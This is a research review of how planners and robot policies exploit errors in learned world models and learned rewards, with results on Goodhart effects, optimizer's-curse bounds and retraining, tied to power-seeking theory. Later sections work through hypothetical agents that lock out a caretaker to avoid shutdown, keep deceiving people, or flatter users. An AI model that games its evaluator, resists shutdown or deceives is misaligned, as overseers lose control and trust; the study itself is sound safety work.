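
Exploits are easy to recognise in video. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes two from a humanoid robot learning to pick up a box. In one, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it untouched. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot and used the resulting data to correct the model.

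These are false options. A robot that could move boxes without touching them could achieve more goals than a real one, so the model overstates the robot's power. But acting on the error only moved the robot's hand to the wrong place. It missed a grasp, but it was still on and could try again, so its other options remained.

Video models can be biased towards predicting success before any policy has been optimised against them. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and actual outcomes for 240 action sequences from four existing policies. A baseline video model often showed the task completed after a failed grasp. On the line fitted to its results, predicted success was about 9% where actual success was zero. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) found that Ctrl-World, a video model for robot arms, also often predicted success from starting positions where the real policy failed.

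The bias can also go the other way. Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *PrimeSim* that a fine-tuned public video model underrated their three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, argue that reinforcement learning amplifies errors in the robot's favour, because it rewards whatever behaviour produces a false success. Their remedies are to start simulated runs near the critical moments of a task and to retrain the video model on data from the improved policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead train a second network to estimate how unreliable each predicted clip is, and reduce the reward accordingly:

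adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × reward

Here H is the estimated unreliability, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a clip with H = 0.5 loses 15% of its reward.

The table shows average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks. In the first two studies, the version without extra safeguards is WMPO, an earlier method.

| Study | Before training in the model | After training without extra safeguards | After training with them |
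|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, four task sets | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, three task sets | 48.7% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| Davies and colleagues, one task set | 61.7% | 73.2% | – |

Even without safeguards, training in the video model raised average success outside it. Adding safeguards raised success further, though Jiang and colleagues also used a better video model, which probably accounts for part of their gain. On the longest tasks in their study, WMPO left success unchanged at 13.8%. Model error there removed the benefit of training but did not make the policy worse.

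Davies and colleagues also report that success inside the model rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, tracking success in the physics simulator almost exactly. They trained for only 200 steps, and the two might diverge with longer optimisation. Published figures that show success rising in a video model while real success falls are hard to find. Singh's comparison comes closest, but that model predicts body measurements rather than video.

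The policies' starting points may explain much of the difference. The video studies began with policies that had already learned from demonstrations and trained them further for only a short time, so the policies probably stayed fairly close to the data. Singh's policies learned to walk from scratch and ended up far from the data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off in filtering simulated experience, where a strict filter discards useful runs and a loose one admits states that the model can't predict. The video studies also don't isolate the source of a false success, which may come from the predicted frames or from the learned reward, a classifier that scores those frames.

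### Planners that search too long

A planner that searches at decision time can exploit a model's errors without being trained itself. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that when the search follows the model's gradient, nothing keeps it near the expert behaviour in the training data. It can then produce the planning equivalent of an adversarial example, an input that makes a network give a badly wrong answer. The paper proposes executing these plans and training the model on the results. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) traces the problem to gradients with respect to the model's latent states. These gradients can be so brittle that the search exploits them instead of finding physically possible movements.

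*CriticJEPA* measures the effect in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach the place shown in a goal image. The robot's world model has three levels, of which the upper two choose subgoals and the lowest chooses movements. The planner starts from random candidates and improves them with up to 90 gradient steps. The researchers saved the simulator's exact state at 720 decision points, executed the plans the search had reached after different numbers of gradient steps, and measured how far each plan left the robot from its subgoal.

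The actual error fell from 25.3 for the random starting plans to 23.0 after ten steps of search, then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, to about 7. The later steps did not improve the movement, but they did little harm, since the plans after 90 steps were still better than the random ones.

A second test asked whether the model could at least choose well among finished plans. At each of 300 saved states, the researchers executed eight plans from each of three sources and compared the model's ranking with the actual results:

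| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | How often the model picked the best plan | Actual error of its pick | Average amount by which predicted error was too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the searched plans was useless. Yet the same model ranked recorded movements fairly well. This is probably because search had already lowered every plan's predicted error, so the remaining differences were mostly mistakes in the predictions. The recorded movements still made poor plans, because the researchers had matched them only to the robot's position and not to its goal.

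*CriticJEPA* therefore has a separate network propose plans that resemble the training data and suit the goal, then uses the world model to choose among them. This raised the success rate in AntMaze from 68% to 79%. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised it to 89%. In a test on a single model, two gradient steps gave 95% success and twenty gave 91%.

The exploited errors sent the robot towards walls. On tasks that the original planner completed only some of the time, 2.3% of subgoals in failed runs were inside a wall and 14.3% were within 0.8 metres of one. Both rates were at least about twice those in successful runs. A subgoal inside a wall is a false option, like the states that Zhao and colleagues describe. However, most subgoals in failed runs were in open space, so walls can't explain every failure. A robot that heads for a wall wastes part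 of its 350 steps, but it can still move through the rest of the maze.

### A stronger optimiser that didn't exploit more

Longer or stronger search doesn't always widen the gap between predicted and actual results. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* compares planners on a simulated robot that has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards, where the first contact ends the episode. The model learned from a fixed log to predict latent states, rewards and the distance to the nearest hazard. Two of the planners, including the cross-entropy method, use sampling. A third solves a series of simplified problems built from the model's gradients, and a hybrid starts this procedure from a sampled plan.

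All four planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for thirty-step plans. These errors are large, comparable to what the robot earned in a whole episode. But the paper attributes them mainly to the network that estimates value beyond the end of the plan, which is deliberately trained to fit the better outcomes in the data. The overestimates are therefore similar because the planners used the same optimistic value estimates, and they provide little evidence that any of the planners sought out errors.

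The comparison also tested the sampling planners with 128 times as many candidates. If every plan's error were independent, the winner's overrating would rise by only about a third under the √(2 log N) formula, so a large change was unlikely. Average returns improved in three of the four cases and fell slightly in the other. On the easier task, the share of episodes with hazard contact rose from 23% to 24% for one sampler and from 18% to 26% for the other, though these increases may be due to chance.

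These results are compatible with those from AntMaze. The hybrid starts from a plausible plan and limits how far each step can move. *CriticJEPA* similarly penalises departures from a proposal. In both cases, a little gradient search near a sensible plan helped. The AntMaze planner that did badly started from random candidates and had no constraint keeping it near the data.

In the hazard experiment, where contact with a hazard ended the episode, between 93% and 98% of contacts followed a plan that the model had already marked as too close to a hazard. The robot usually went ahead because its planner had found no better plan. For the hybrid and the samplers, a false prediction of safety led to contact in only 5 to 13 of 720 episodes.

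The training data may explain why this model predicted danger and Singh's didn't. About 90% of the recorded runs for the harder hazard task included a contact, whereas Singh's log contained no falls. But the data wasn't the only difference, because the hazard robot also had sensors that measured distance to danger. Examples of failure also don't always prevent exploitable errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model learned from thousands of deaths, since the random player nearly always died. It still had an exploitable error in predicting an earlier step, whether a monster would fire at all.

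### Survival as a goal and survival as a means

Survival is the goal in Doom, whereas in the power-seeking theorems it is a means to many different ends. ANYmal is closer to the theorems because it needs to stay upright to follow its commands, but Singh tested only that one task. The theorems concern the share of reward functions for which an agent avoids shutdown, which an experiment with one reward function can't measure.

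These tasks also offer few ways to gain control. The AntMaze robot can reach the same places whichever corridor it tries first, and the box-lifting robot can't acquire resources or influence who is able to switch it off. Usually the most an agent can lose is the rest of an episode. The searches are also short. Planners in the hazard experiment looked 10 to 30 steps ahead and used a value estimate for everything later, while Turner and colleagues proved their shutdown result for agents that care about an unlimited future. The experiments therefore show that agents exploit errors in learned dynamics, and sometimes don't survive as a result, but they can't show whether such errors displace a general tendency to seek power.

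A suitable test would use one log, one learned model and hundreds of reward functions, in an environment where some choices permanently reduce what the agent can do. Researchers would compare how often the planner makes those choices when it uses the learned model and when it uses the exact simulator. The AntMaze researchers already had much of what this test requires, since they could restore any saved state and execute any plan from it. They would need to add an irreversible shutdown zone to the maze and sample many goals.

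Such a test would also correct for researchers' tendency to notice some exploits more than others. A robot that falls over in every episode is obviously faulty, but an error that makes a robot avoid visible failure can look like competence. Singh trained policies in nine versions of the original developers' model, eight of them compressed. In the two most damaged versions, the policies never fell, because they stood still and ignored every command. They ranked third and fourth of the nine by the measure of return that Singh had chosen in advance.

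## Experiments with errors in learned rewards

The video studies left it unclear whether a false success came from the predicted frames or from the learned reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* separates the two by giving a planner the true physics simulator, so that it predicts every movement correctly, and a reward function learned from preferences. The planner's failures therefore come from the learned reward, except for some caused by planning only a short way ahead.

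### Exact dynamics and a learned reward

The planner starts from a copied policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step it takes this policy's plan for the next 20 steps, makes 256 noisy variants and runs each one in the simulator. A small network, the *scorer*, predicts the reward at each step. The planner then averages the 256 plans and executes the first action of the average. Each plan's weight is proportional to

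exp(predicted return / λ)

The researchers call λ the temperature, and it controls how strongly the planner favours high scores. In the Doom experiment, the temperature instead controlled the model's randomness. In their "gentle" search, λ is 3, and a plan that scores three points more than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight. In "hard" search, λ is 0.01, and the top plan gets almost all the weight.

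The scorer learns from pairs of short clips, for which a labeller says which is better. Training fits the scorer's predictions to these choices on the assumption that the labeller prefers clip A to clip B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R is a clip's total predicted reward. An answer of "can't tell" counts as 50%.

Crowd workers supplied 2,000 comparisons for each of two simulated walkers, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For tasks with a robot arm, the labels came either from a program that ranked 86–88% of pairs correctly or from the researchers themselves, who compared clips blind. The table shows the average true return:

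| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy without a planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

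With a learned reward, hard search did worse than gentle search in every column, and worse than using no planner. The scorer trained on human labels predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, the best of any scorer in the study, but hard search using it opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten of its runs.

With the true reward, the same search beat the copied policy on every task except hopper, where the robot usually fell before the episode ended. A 20-step plan was too short to show that a fall was coming. Since the hopper fell even with the true reward, its falls are weak evidence about how reward errors affect survival.

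A stronger optimiser, a version of the cross-entropy method, did even worse with the learned reward on the arm tasks. It gained the most from the true reward, but with the learned one it scored about 70 on the plate task and never succeeded. The method favoured plans on which several scorers disagreed, but it failed in the same way when the researchers removed this preference.

Search against a learned reward can also help. On a task where the arm opens a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, however many labels the scorer had. Randomly varying the copied plan lowered the return only slightly on this task, and selecting among the variants with the scorer more than made up for the loss. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, with a return of 948, but its return on the plate task was still only 319.

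### The pairs a person couldn't tell apart

The researcher who labelled the 300 drawer pairs answered "can't tell" for 55 of them, and these turned out to matter most. On the other 245, the researcher agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time.

To show this, the researchers trained new scorers on the same clips, ordered by true return. With all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they dropped the 55 close pairs instead, hard search never opened the drawer.

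This makes sense because the planner's 256 candidates are all variants of one plan, so picking the best is like ranking clips that a person can barely tell apart. In one recorded run with the human-label scorer, the arm made a pulling movement about 10 cm in front of the handle without touching it.

The human labels did better on the plate task, however, where hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs.

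### A bound on the harm from search

Suppose the planner first gives all its candidates equal weight, then shifts weight towards those with high scores. The scorer predicts that this shift will raise the average return by some amount, and the true gain may be different. The researchers prove that

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidates, and s measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights:

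s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

where wᵢ is a plan's weight as a multiple of an equal share. If nothing moves, s is 0. If all the weight goes to the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1), which is about 16 for the single best of 256.

With four candidates and all the weight on one, the values of w are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so s is √3, or about 1.7. If σₑ is 1, the true gain can be up to 1.7 lower than predicted. This worst case occurs when the scorer overrates the chosen plan by 1.7 and underrates each of the others by 0.6. The bound follows from writing the gap between predicted and true gain as the average of (wᵢ − 1) times each plan's error, measured from the mean error, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

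The typical loss can be much smaller. If the errors are independent and normal, the optimizer's curse makes the best-looking of 256 equally good plans look only about 2.8σₑ better than it is. But knowing only σₑ isn't enough to rule out a loss of 16σₑ. Adding candidates makes a gain harder to guarantee, because with N candidates the top plan's lead grows roughly with √(2 log N), while the possible loss grows with √N. With normally distributed scores, choosing the top-scoring plan of 256 guarantees a gain only if predicted and true returns correlate above about 0.98.

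A gentler rule gives no weight to plans below a cutoff and weights the rest by how far they exceed it, with λ chosen so that λ × s = σₑ. This rule can guarantee a gain whenever the correlation across the candidates is positive. If the error varies as much as the scores do, no rule can guarantee a gain, and keeping the weights equal is safest.

σₑ concerns the variants the planner is comparing at that moment, so accuracy on held-out clips from the original data doesn't measure it. The 500-label drawer scorer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If scores and returns are both roughly normal, this corresponds to ranking 52% of pairs correctly. By contrast, the hopper scorer's step-by-step predictions on the labelled data had a correlation of just 0.08 with the true reward, but across the planner's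 candidates the correlation was 0.66.

### Overrated states and abandoned plans

The researchers also tracked how the scorer rated the episodes that the robot actually carried out. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this rating rose sharply as search intensified, while the true return fell. In a recorded run, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stayed there. The researchers interpret this as extremal Goodhart, in which search reaches states that the scorer overrates.

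The scorer's rating of the executed episode also fell on the plate task and on the drawer task with human labels, so the planner was failing even by the measure it was maximising. The researchers explain that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good, then replanned at the next step before the predicted reward arrived. They describe this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step.

They caution that both patterns are their interpretation of the results, not proven mechanisms. A test with several scorers gives this interpretation some support. When the planner subtracted the disagreement among five scorers from their average score, the drawer opened in all ten runs with synthetic labels, for a return of 801. The same penalty helped little on the plate task (a return of 406) or the drawer task with human labels (261). This is what we would expect if the scorers disagreed about unfamiliar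 states but made the same mistakes about small variations on a familiar plan. But unfamiliar states can't be the whole explanation, because on the window task most of the states the robot visited were outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped.

The distinction matters for power-seeking because gaining control of something usually takes many consistent steps. A planner that settles in an overrated state could still carry out a long plan to get there. A planner that abandons each plan soon after choosing it would probably be bad at gaining power, even if it kept choosing plans that aimed at power.

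### Checking and relabelling the planner's own choices

The researchers' safest remedy measures the scorer where the planner uses it. A judge ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, and c is the share that the scorer puts in the same order. The estimated correlation is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

so agreement on 60% of pairs gives a correlation of about 0.31. The planner takes σₑ to be √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the current scores, then uses the gentler weighting rule. If c is 50% or lower, it doesn't search.

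With this rule, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. Its returns with synthetic labels were 840 and 959, or 94% and 86% of the copied policy's. With the human-label scorer, the planner never searched. The rule is safe largely because it makes the planner do very little, and running the copied policy directly would have been better on these tasks. On hopper, the rule brought a small gain, from 502 to 539.

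The rule also depends on an independent judge. In the main tests the judge was the true return, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. When the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10. Both researchers answered "can't tell" for about 70% of the pairs, and a statistical correction for those answers raised the first researcher's result to 10 of 10.

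Labeling the planner's own episodes helped more than any change to the search. The researchers trained a scorer on 250 synthetic labels, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on the resulting episodes. Hard search then scored 834 on the drawer, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the score to 975, which is higher than the copied policy's score and about the same as the score with 2,000 labels from the original data.

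Simpler systems have the same problem. Some robots sample several possible actions and execute the one that a learned verifier rates highest. When the verifier was trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 noisy actions scored 530 on the drawer, while taking a single noisy action scored 755. When it was trained on 2,000 comparisons, choosing did better than taking a single action for every number of actions tested.

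### Reward errors compared with dynamics errors

The researchers also replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model, an ensemble of five networks fitted to logged transitions. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of error in one planner, using hard search throughout:

| Dynamics | Reward | Cheetah | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 980 | 1,090 |
| Learned | True | 688 | 1,013 |
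| True | Learned | 262 | 504 |
| Learned | Learned | 255 | 650 |

The planner with a learned dynamics model and the true reward still did much better than the copied policy, which scored 412 and 898. It did worse with a learned reward, whichever dynamics it used. On the drawer, the planner with both kinds of error outscored the one with only a reward error, though this may be chance because there were so few runs.

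One likely reason for the difference is that every logged transition shows exactly what happened next, whereas a comparison of two clips gives only a single preference for dozens of steps. Different data could reverse the result. For example, a perfect reward function wouldn't have supplied the falls missing from the log of Singh's walking robot.

### Agents that maximise an evaluation

In all these experiments, the planner maximised only the scorer's output. Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that any sufficiently capable agent of this kind will search for its evaluator's mistakes.

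Their example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard. At first, he would behave the same either way. But a boy who cares about ratings learns to predict them. He might notice that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher, and spend less time on his work as a result. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

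The boy exploits a mistake in his own model of his mother, so he doesn't need to deceive his actual mother. A planner with a fixed reward network can likewise exploit errors in that network. Turner and Baker contrast this with someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. That person uses an evaluation to choose but doesn't search for whatever would score highest. Turner and Baker don't expect anyone to find an evaluator that can withstand a capable search over all possible plans, so they advise against building agents that depend on one.

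The drawer results fit this argument on a small scale, because searching harder found worse plans. The window task shows that a limited search can still help when the evaluator is imperfect. Turner and Baker wouldn't deny this, since their claim is about far more capable agents that choose from far more plans.

In the discussion under the essay, one objector pointed out that maximising a fixed utility function over all plans is the textbook definition of an optimal agent. If so, the criticism also applies to the agents in the power-seeking theorems. Another argued that an agent that searches for the best plan will outcompete one that doesn't. Turner replied that searching every plan wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its evaluator against plans that its own search produces. A reflective agent would foresee this and avoid searching where it expects to fool itself. The objector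 answered that people already restrict their search in this way and still talk themselves into cults and strange ideologies. Turner accepted that this sometimes happens, but maintained that it's much worse to build an agent that tries to find plans that fool it.

Commenters also discussed agents that start from plausible plans and adjust them towards ones that work. One suggested that people do something like this, and that the result is very different from maximising a score. Another replied that it is roughly equivalent to maximising the score minus a penalty for departing from the plausible plans.

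*Goodhart in the Planner* happens to test that compromise. Its exponential weights maximise predicted return minus λ times a measure of how far the planner departs from equal weights on its candidates, which are all variants of a competent plan. With human labels, the drawer return stayed at 851 when λ was high but fell to 216 when it was low. Starting from sensible plans wasn't enough by itself. The planner considered only small changes to what the copied policy would do next, but over a 150-step episode these changes could take the arm into a corner where the policy would never have gone.

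### Whether an overrated plan requires power

A commenter in the discussion raised an objection relevant to power-seeking, arguing that if the evaluator exists only inside the agent's head, the chance of fooling it seems unrelated to how open-ended the agent's environment is or to dangerous actions. On open-endedness, Turner replied that an evaluator is harder to make robust when more can happen and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. That reply leaves open whether a plan that exploits the evaluator would be dangerous.

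If an evaluator rates whole plans and mispredicts where they lead, the highest-rated plan could be almost anything, such as scribbling on a blackboard, which requires only a piece of chalk. Such a plan would involve gaining power only by accident. An agent that predicts consequences correctly and is wrong only about their value could gain power deliberately, because it can work out what it needs to reach the overrated outcome and keep it.

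The cup robot can illustrate this, with exact dynamics and its false reward of 6 for every minute of spinning in the corridor. In its model, spinning until the caretaker switches it off is worth 10.9, and the kitchen is worth 10. Suppose the corridor door also has a bolt, which the robot needs one minute to close and which then keeps the caretaker out for good. If the robot survives that minute, it expects 6 per minute forever, worth 60. Bolting the door is therefore worth

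0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 27

so the robot bolts the door. A twin with the correct reward would go straight to the kitchen and leave the bolt alone, so this is imitation. The caretaker is locked out all the same.

If the false reward comes only once, the robot has no reason to bolt the door. Suppose its model predicts a reward of 20 for the first spin of a shift and nothing for later spins. Spinning at once and then going to the kitchen, if the robot is still on, is worth 24.5. Bolting the door first would lower this to about 13, because the caretaker might switch the robot off before it had spun. So the robot accepts a 50% chance of shutdown that its twin would avoid, and the error displaces power-seeking.

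If the reward predictor counted photographs of cups as cups and added up their rewards, the robot would similarly benefit from more resources, such as paper, storage and time to print. If a single photograph earned the highest possible score, the robot would gain nothing from printing more, though it might still have reason to protect the one it had.

These calculations follow from the definitions, and the experiments in *Goodhart in the Planner* can't test them. The planner with the true simulator combined correct predictions with a wrong reward, but it looked only 20 steps ahead and nothing in its environment could switch the arm off, so gaining power first would not have helped it move its hand to the wrong place.

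An agent that knows its evaluator is unreliable may have a further reason to seek power. One commenter argued that uncertainty about distant outcomes leads sensible planners to keep their options open whatever their utility function, and considered this good news because small mistakes in the utility function would then matter less. For example, if two rooms have independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that can't yet tell which is better expects 1/2 from committing to one now and 2/3 from waiting until it can tell. A planner that trusts its current scores sees no benefit in waiting.

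This doesn't obviously help with an off switch, because shutdown would end the wait. The commenter also proposed replacing strict maximisation with a rule that makes the agent more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. Another participant replied that such an agent would still avoid shutdown almost every time if it expected to lose a great deal by being shut down.

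## Whether model errors survive further learning

A planner can discover that an option exists only in its model by acting on it. If the robot at the fork sets off for an imaginary room, it ends up somewhere else, and the failure gives it the data to correct its model. An option that really does increase its control works as predicted, so experience confirms it. Model exploitation might therefore be temporary, and the agent would then behave more as the power-seeking theorems predict. Whether this happens depends on which errors an agent's own experience can correct.

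### Errors that a planner never tests

Suppose the robot in the building with six false rooms off the hall starts every shift at the fork with the same reward function, and engineers delete from its model any room it fails to find. The robot tests a false room only if the room's predicted reward is higher than the rewards of all four real outcomes. The chance of this is one in five, so the robot tests 1.2 of the six rooms on average. After that, it behaves exactly like an otherwise identical robot with a correct model, although its own model still contains 4.8 false rooms on average.

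Those rooms can mislead the robot again when it gets a new job. With a second, independent reward function, it tests 0.96 more rooms on average. After m reward functions, an average of 6 × 0.8ᵐ rooms remain untested, or about 0.6 after ten. A robot that does only one job may keep most of its errors.

When a robot's model includes nonexistent rooms beyond the loading bay, the error is harder to correct because the technician switches the robot off before it can look for them. If engineers record each shutdown as a failure, an average of 1.2 shutdowns is enough to correct the error. If the log ends at the bay without recording the shutdown, the same robots enter it on every shift. Learning from incomplete logs would therefore correct errors that keep robots on but preserve those that lead to shutdown.

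Correcting an error doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. The false reward of 6 per minute gave the cup robot a reason to bolt the corridor door, which it did before it started spinning. Its first spin yielded a reward of 0, and after retraining it went to the kitchen, but the door was still bolted and the caretaker was still locked out.

A planner has much less chance of correcting an error that makes an option look worse than it is. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the planner never plans to go through it, so the log never contains an example of the door opening. Penalties for model uncertainty make such errors more likely to persist, since they steer the agent away from places where it has little data. Deliberate exploration would help, but a planner that only maximises predicted return explores only by accident. An error that hides a way to gain control can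 therefore last a long time.

### Retraining on the planner's own failures

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, tried to remove a false option by retraining. Their planner, RP1, is a small neural network that starts with a blank plan and revises it eight times. Before each revision, a learned world model predicts where the current plan leads, and a second network, the critic, estimates how many steps would then remain to the goal. RP1 is trained to make this estimate as low as possible for its final plan. The world model stays fixed throughout, so training rewards plans that exploit its mistakes as much as plans that work.

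In the hardest task, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a target position, using only camera images. In RP1's failures on this task, Sommer and Schilling found that LeWorldModel, one of their two world models, often predicted that the cube would attach to the arm after the gripper had missed it. More search can't fix this, because the model gives a missed grasp the same score as a successful one.

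They therefore ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results in equal parts with the original expert data, fine-tuned the world model on the mixture and trained RP1 again. They did this twice for each world model and reported whichever round scored better on separate validation tasks. An arm that did nothing at all succeeded in 56% of tasks, so they also calculated an adjusted score:

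adjusted score = (success rate − 56) / (100 − 56)

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, one round | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM, two rounds | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

With PLDM, the other world model, retraining removed more than half of the failures. With LeWorldModel, Sommer and Schilling report far fewer false grasps but give no count, and the gain in success was smaller. On the validation tasks, a second round of retraining raised success with PLDM from 83.25% to 90.33% but left it almost unchanged with LeWorldModel, going from 93% to 92.75%. Some of the improvement may have come from having more data of any kind, since Sommer and Schilling compared the retrained planners only with the original ones.

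Sommer and Schilling conclude that retraining reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that predicting when it will recur "remains open". Each round trains a new planner against a new model, which has its own errors.

The conditions also favoured learning, because the arm stays on after missing a cube, the camera records the miss, and the researchers deliberately looked for failures. The success rate is an average over many target positions, so it resembles a narrow version of suboptimal POWER, and retraining raised the arm's real ability to achieve goals. Researchers can't use a task without an off switch to test whether the arm would use that ability to gain more control.

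### What competence implies about a model

The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, that an algorithm can recover a model of the environment from a capable agent's choices, comes with a bound on the error. It applies to an MDP without rewards, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then pushing a door, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if it achieves every one of these goals with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would. The algorithm's estimate of each transition probability P is then wrong by at most

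√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The algorithm offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot must push a sticky door 20 times, and the door opens on 30% of pushes. If the robot first turns left, its goal is to see the door open at most k times. If it first turns right, its goal is to see the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence the door, so only its first turn matters. A perfect agent turns right for every k up to 5 and left from 6 onwards, which reveals that it expects about six openings in 20.

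For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error bound for a transition with a 50% probability is 0.075. With 1,001 subgoals, it falls to 0.024. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at 101 subgoals is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. The permitted error falls below the true probability only when the goals have more than 2,200 subgoals.

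If an agent cares only about the next step, its world model may be wrong in any way. The paper proves this by constructing an agent that chooses optimally for every one-step goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

Real agents tend to fail completely at some goals, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. In the paper's experiments, such agents acted in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

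The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its bound is looser and the failure rate must stay below one half. For the 50% transition above, the permitted error rises from 0.075 to 0.12. For a transition that never happens, it is about 0.03. A general agent could therefore act as though a false door opened about 3% of the time, but not as though it always opened.

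Both theorems require every state to be reachable from every other, so neither applies to a building with a final "off" state, although they could apply to the rest of the building. They also show only that a competent agent must have an accurate world model. A planner that keeps pursuing false options will fail at some goals, which means it isn't yet a general agent, but the theorems don't imply that more training will make it one.

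### Errors that produce their own evidence

More data may not help an agent whose model can't represent the truth. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse such agents using the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, an idea from economics. The agent has a set of models it can learn, all of which may be wrong. It learns whichever model in the set best fits the results of its actions, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An action is an equilibrium if it is the best choice according to a model that best fits the data from taking that action.

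In their two-action example, a chatbot can flatter a user by agreeing with a mistake or be honest and correct it. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 90% of honest ones. The chatbot's model has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts approval with probability θ for flattery and 1 − θ for honesty, so it can't represent users who usually approve of both. A chatbot that always flatters learns θ = 0.6, predicts that users would approve of only 40% of honest answers, and keeps flattering. A chatbot that always corrects mistakes learns θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting them. Both actions are equilibria, although honesty earns more approval.

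Occasional experiments don't free the flatterer. In general, the chatbot learns

θ = 0.6 × (share of flattering answers) + 0.1 × (share of honest answers)

If the chatbot gives an honest answer one time in ten, θ is 0.55 and flattery still looks better. Honesty looks better only once more than 20% of the answers are honest. If users approve of fewer than half of the answers of each kind, the data from each action makes the other look better. Neither action is then an equilibrium, and the chatbot can switch back and forth indefinitely.

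The same arithmetic can apply to shutdown. In one hypothetical case, a robot can spend each shift in a workshop or a library, with equal reward. A caretaker visits the workshop on 40% of shifts, the library on 10% and neither on the rest, and switches off the robot on finding it. The robot's model assumes that the caretaker is always in one room or the other. If the robot starts in the workshop, it meets the caretaker on 40% of shifts, infers that the caretaker spends the other 60% in the library, and stays where it is. With a correct model, it would move to the library and be shut down a quarter as often. The robot can stay in the workshop indefinitely, because every shift there supports its false inference about the library.

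Xu and colleagues also model an agent that can deceive people. It gets a reward of 100 for successful deception, −100 for getting caught and 10 for honesty, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Suppose the agent can't represent a chance of detection above 10%. Even if people catch it every time, it settles on 10% as the closest available estimate, expects an average reward of 80 from deception, and keeps deceiving them.

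An honest agent in the same situation never learns how likely detection is. If it could believe either that detection is likely or that it is unlikely, its honesty may depend on a belief it has never tested. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment. Similarly, an agent might leave an off switch alone because its model underestimates its chance of disabling the switch. It would look docile, and ordinary experience would give it no reason to change its estimate.

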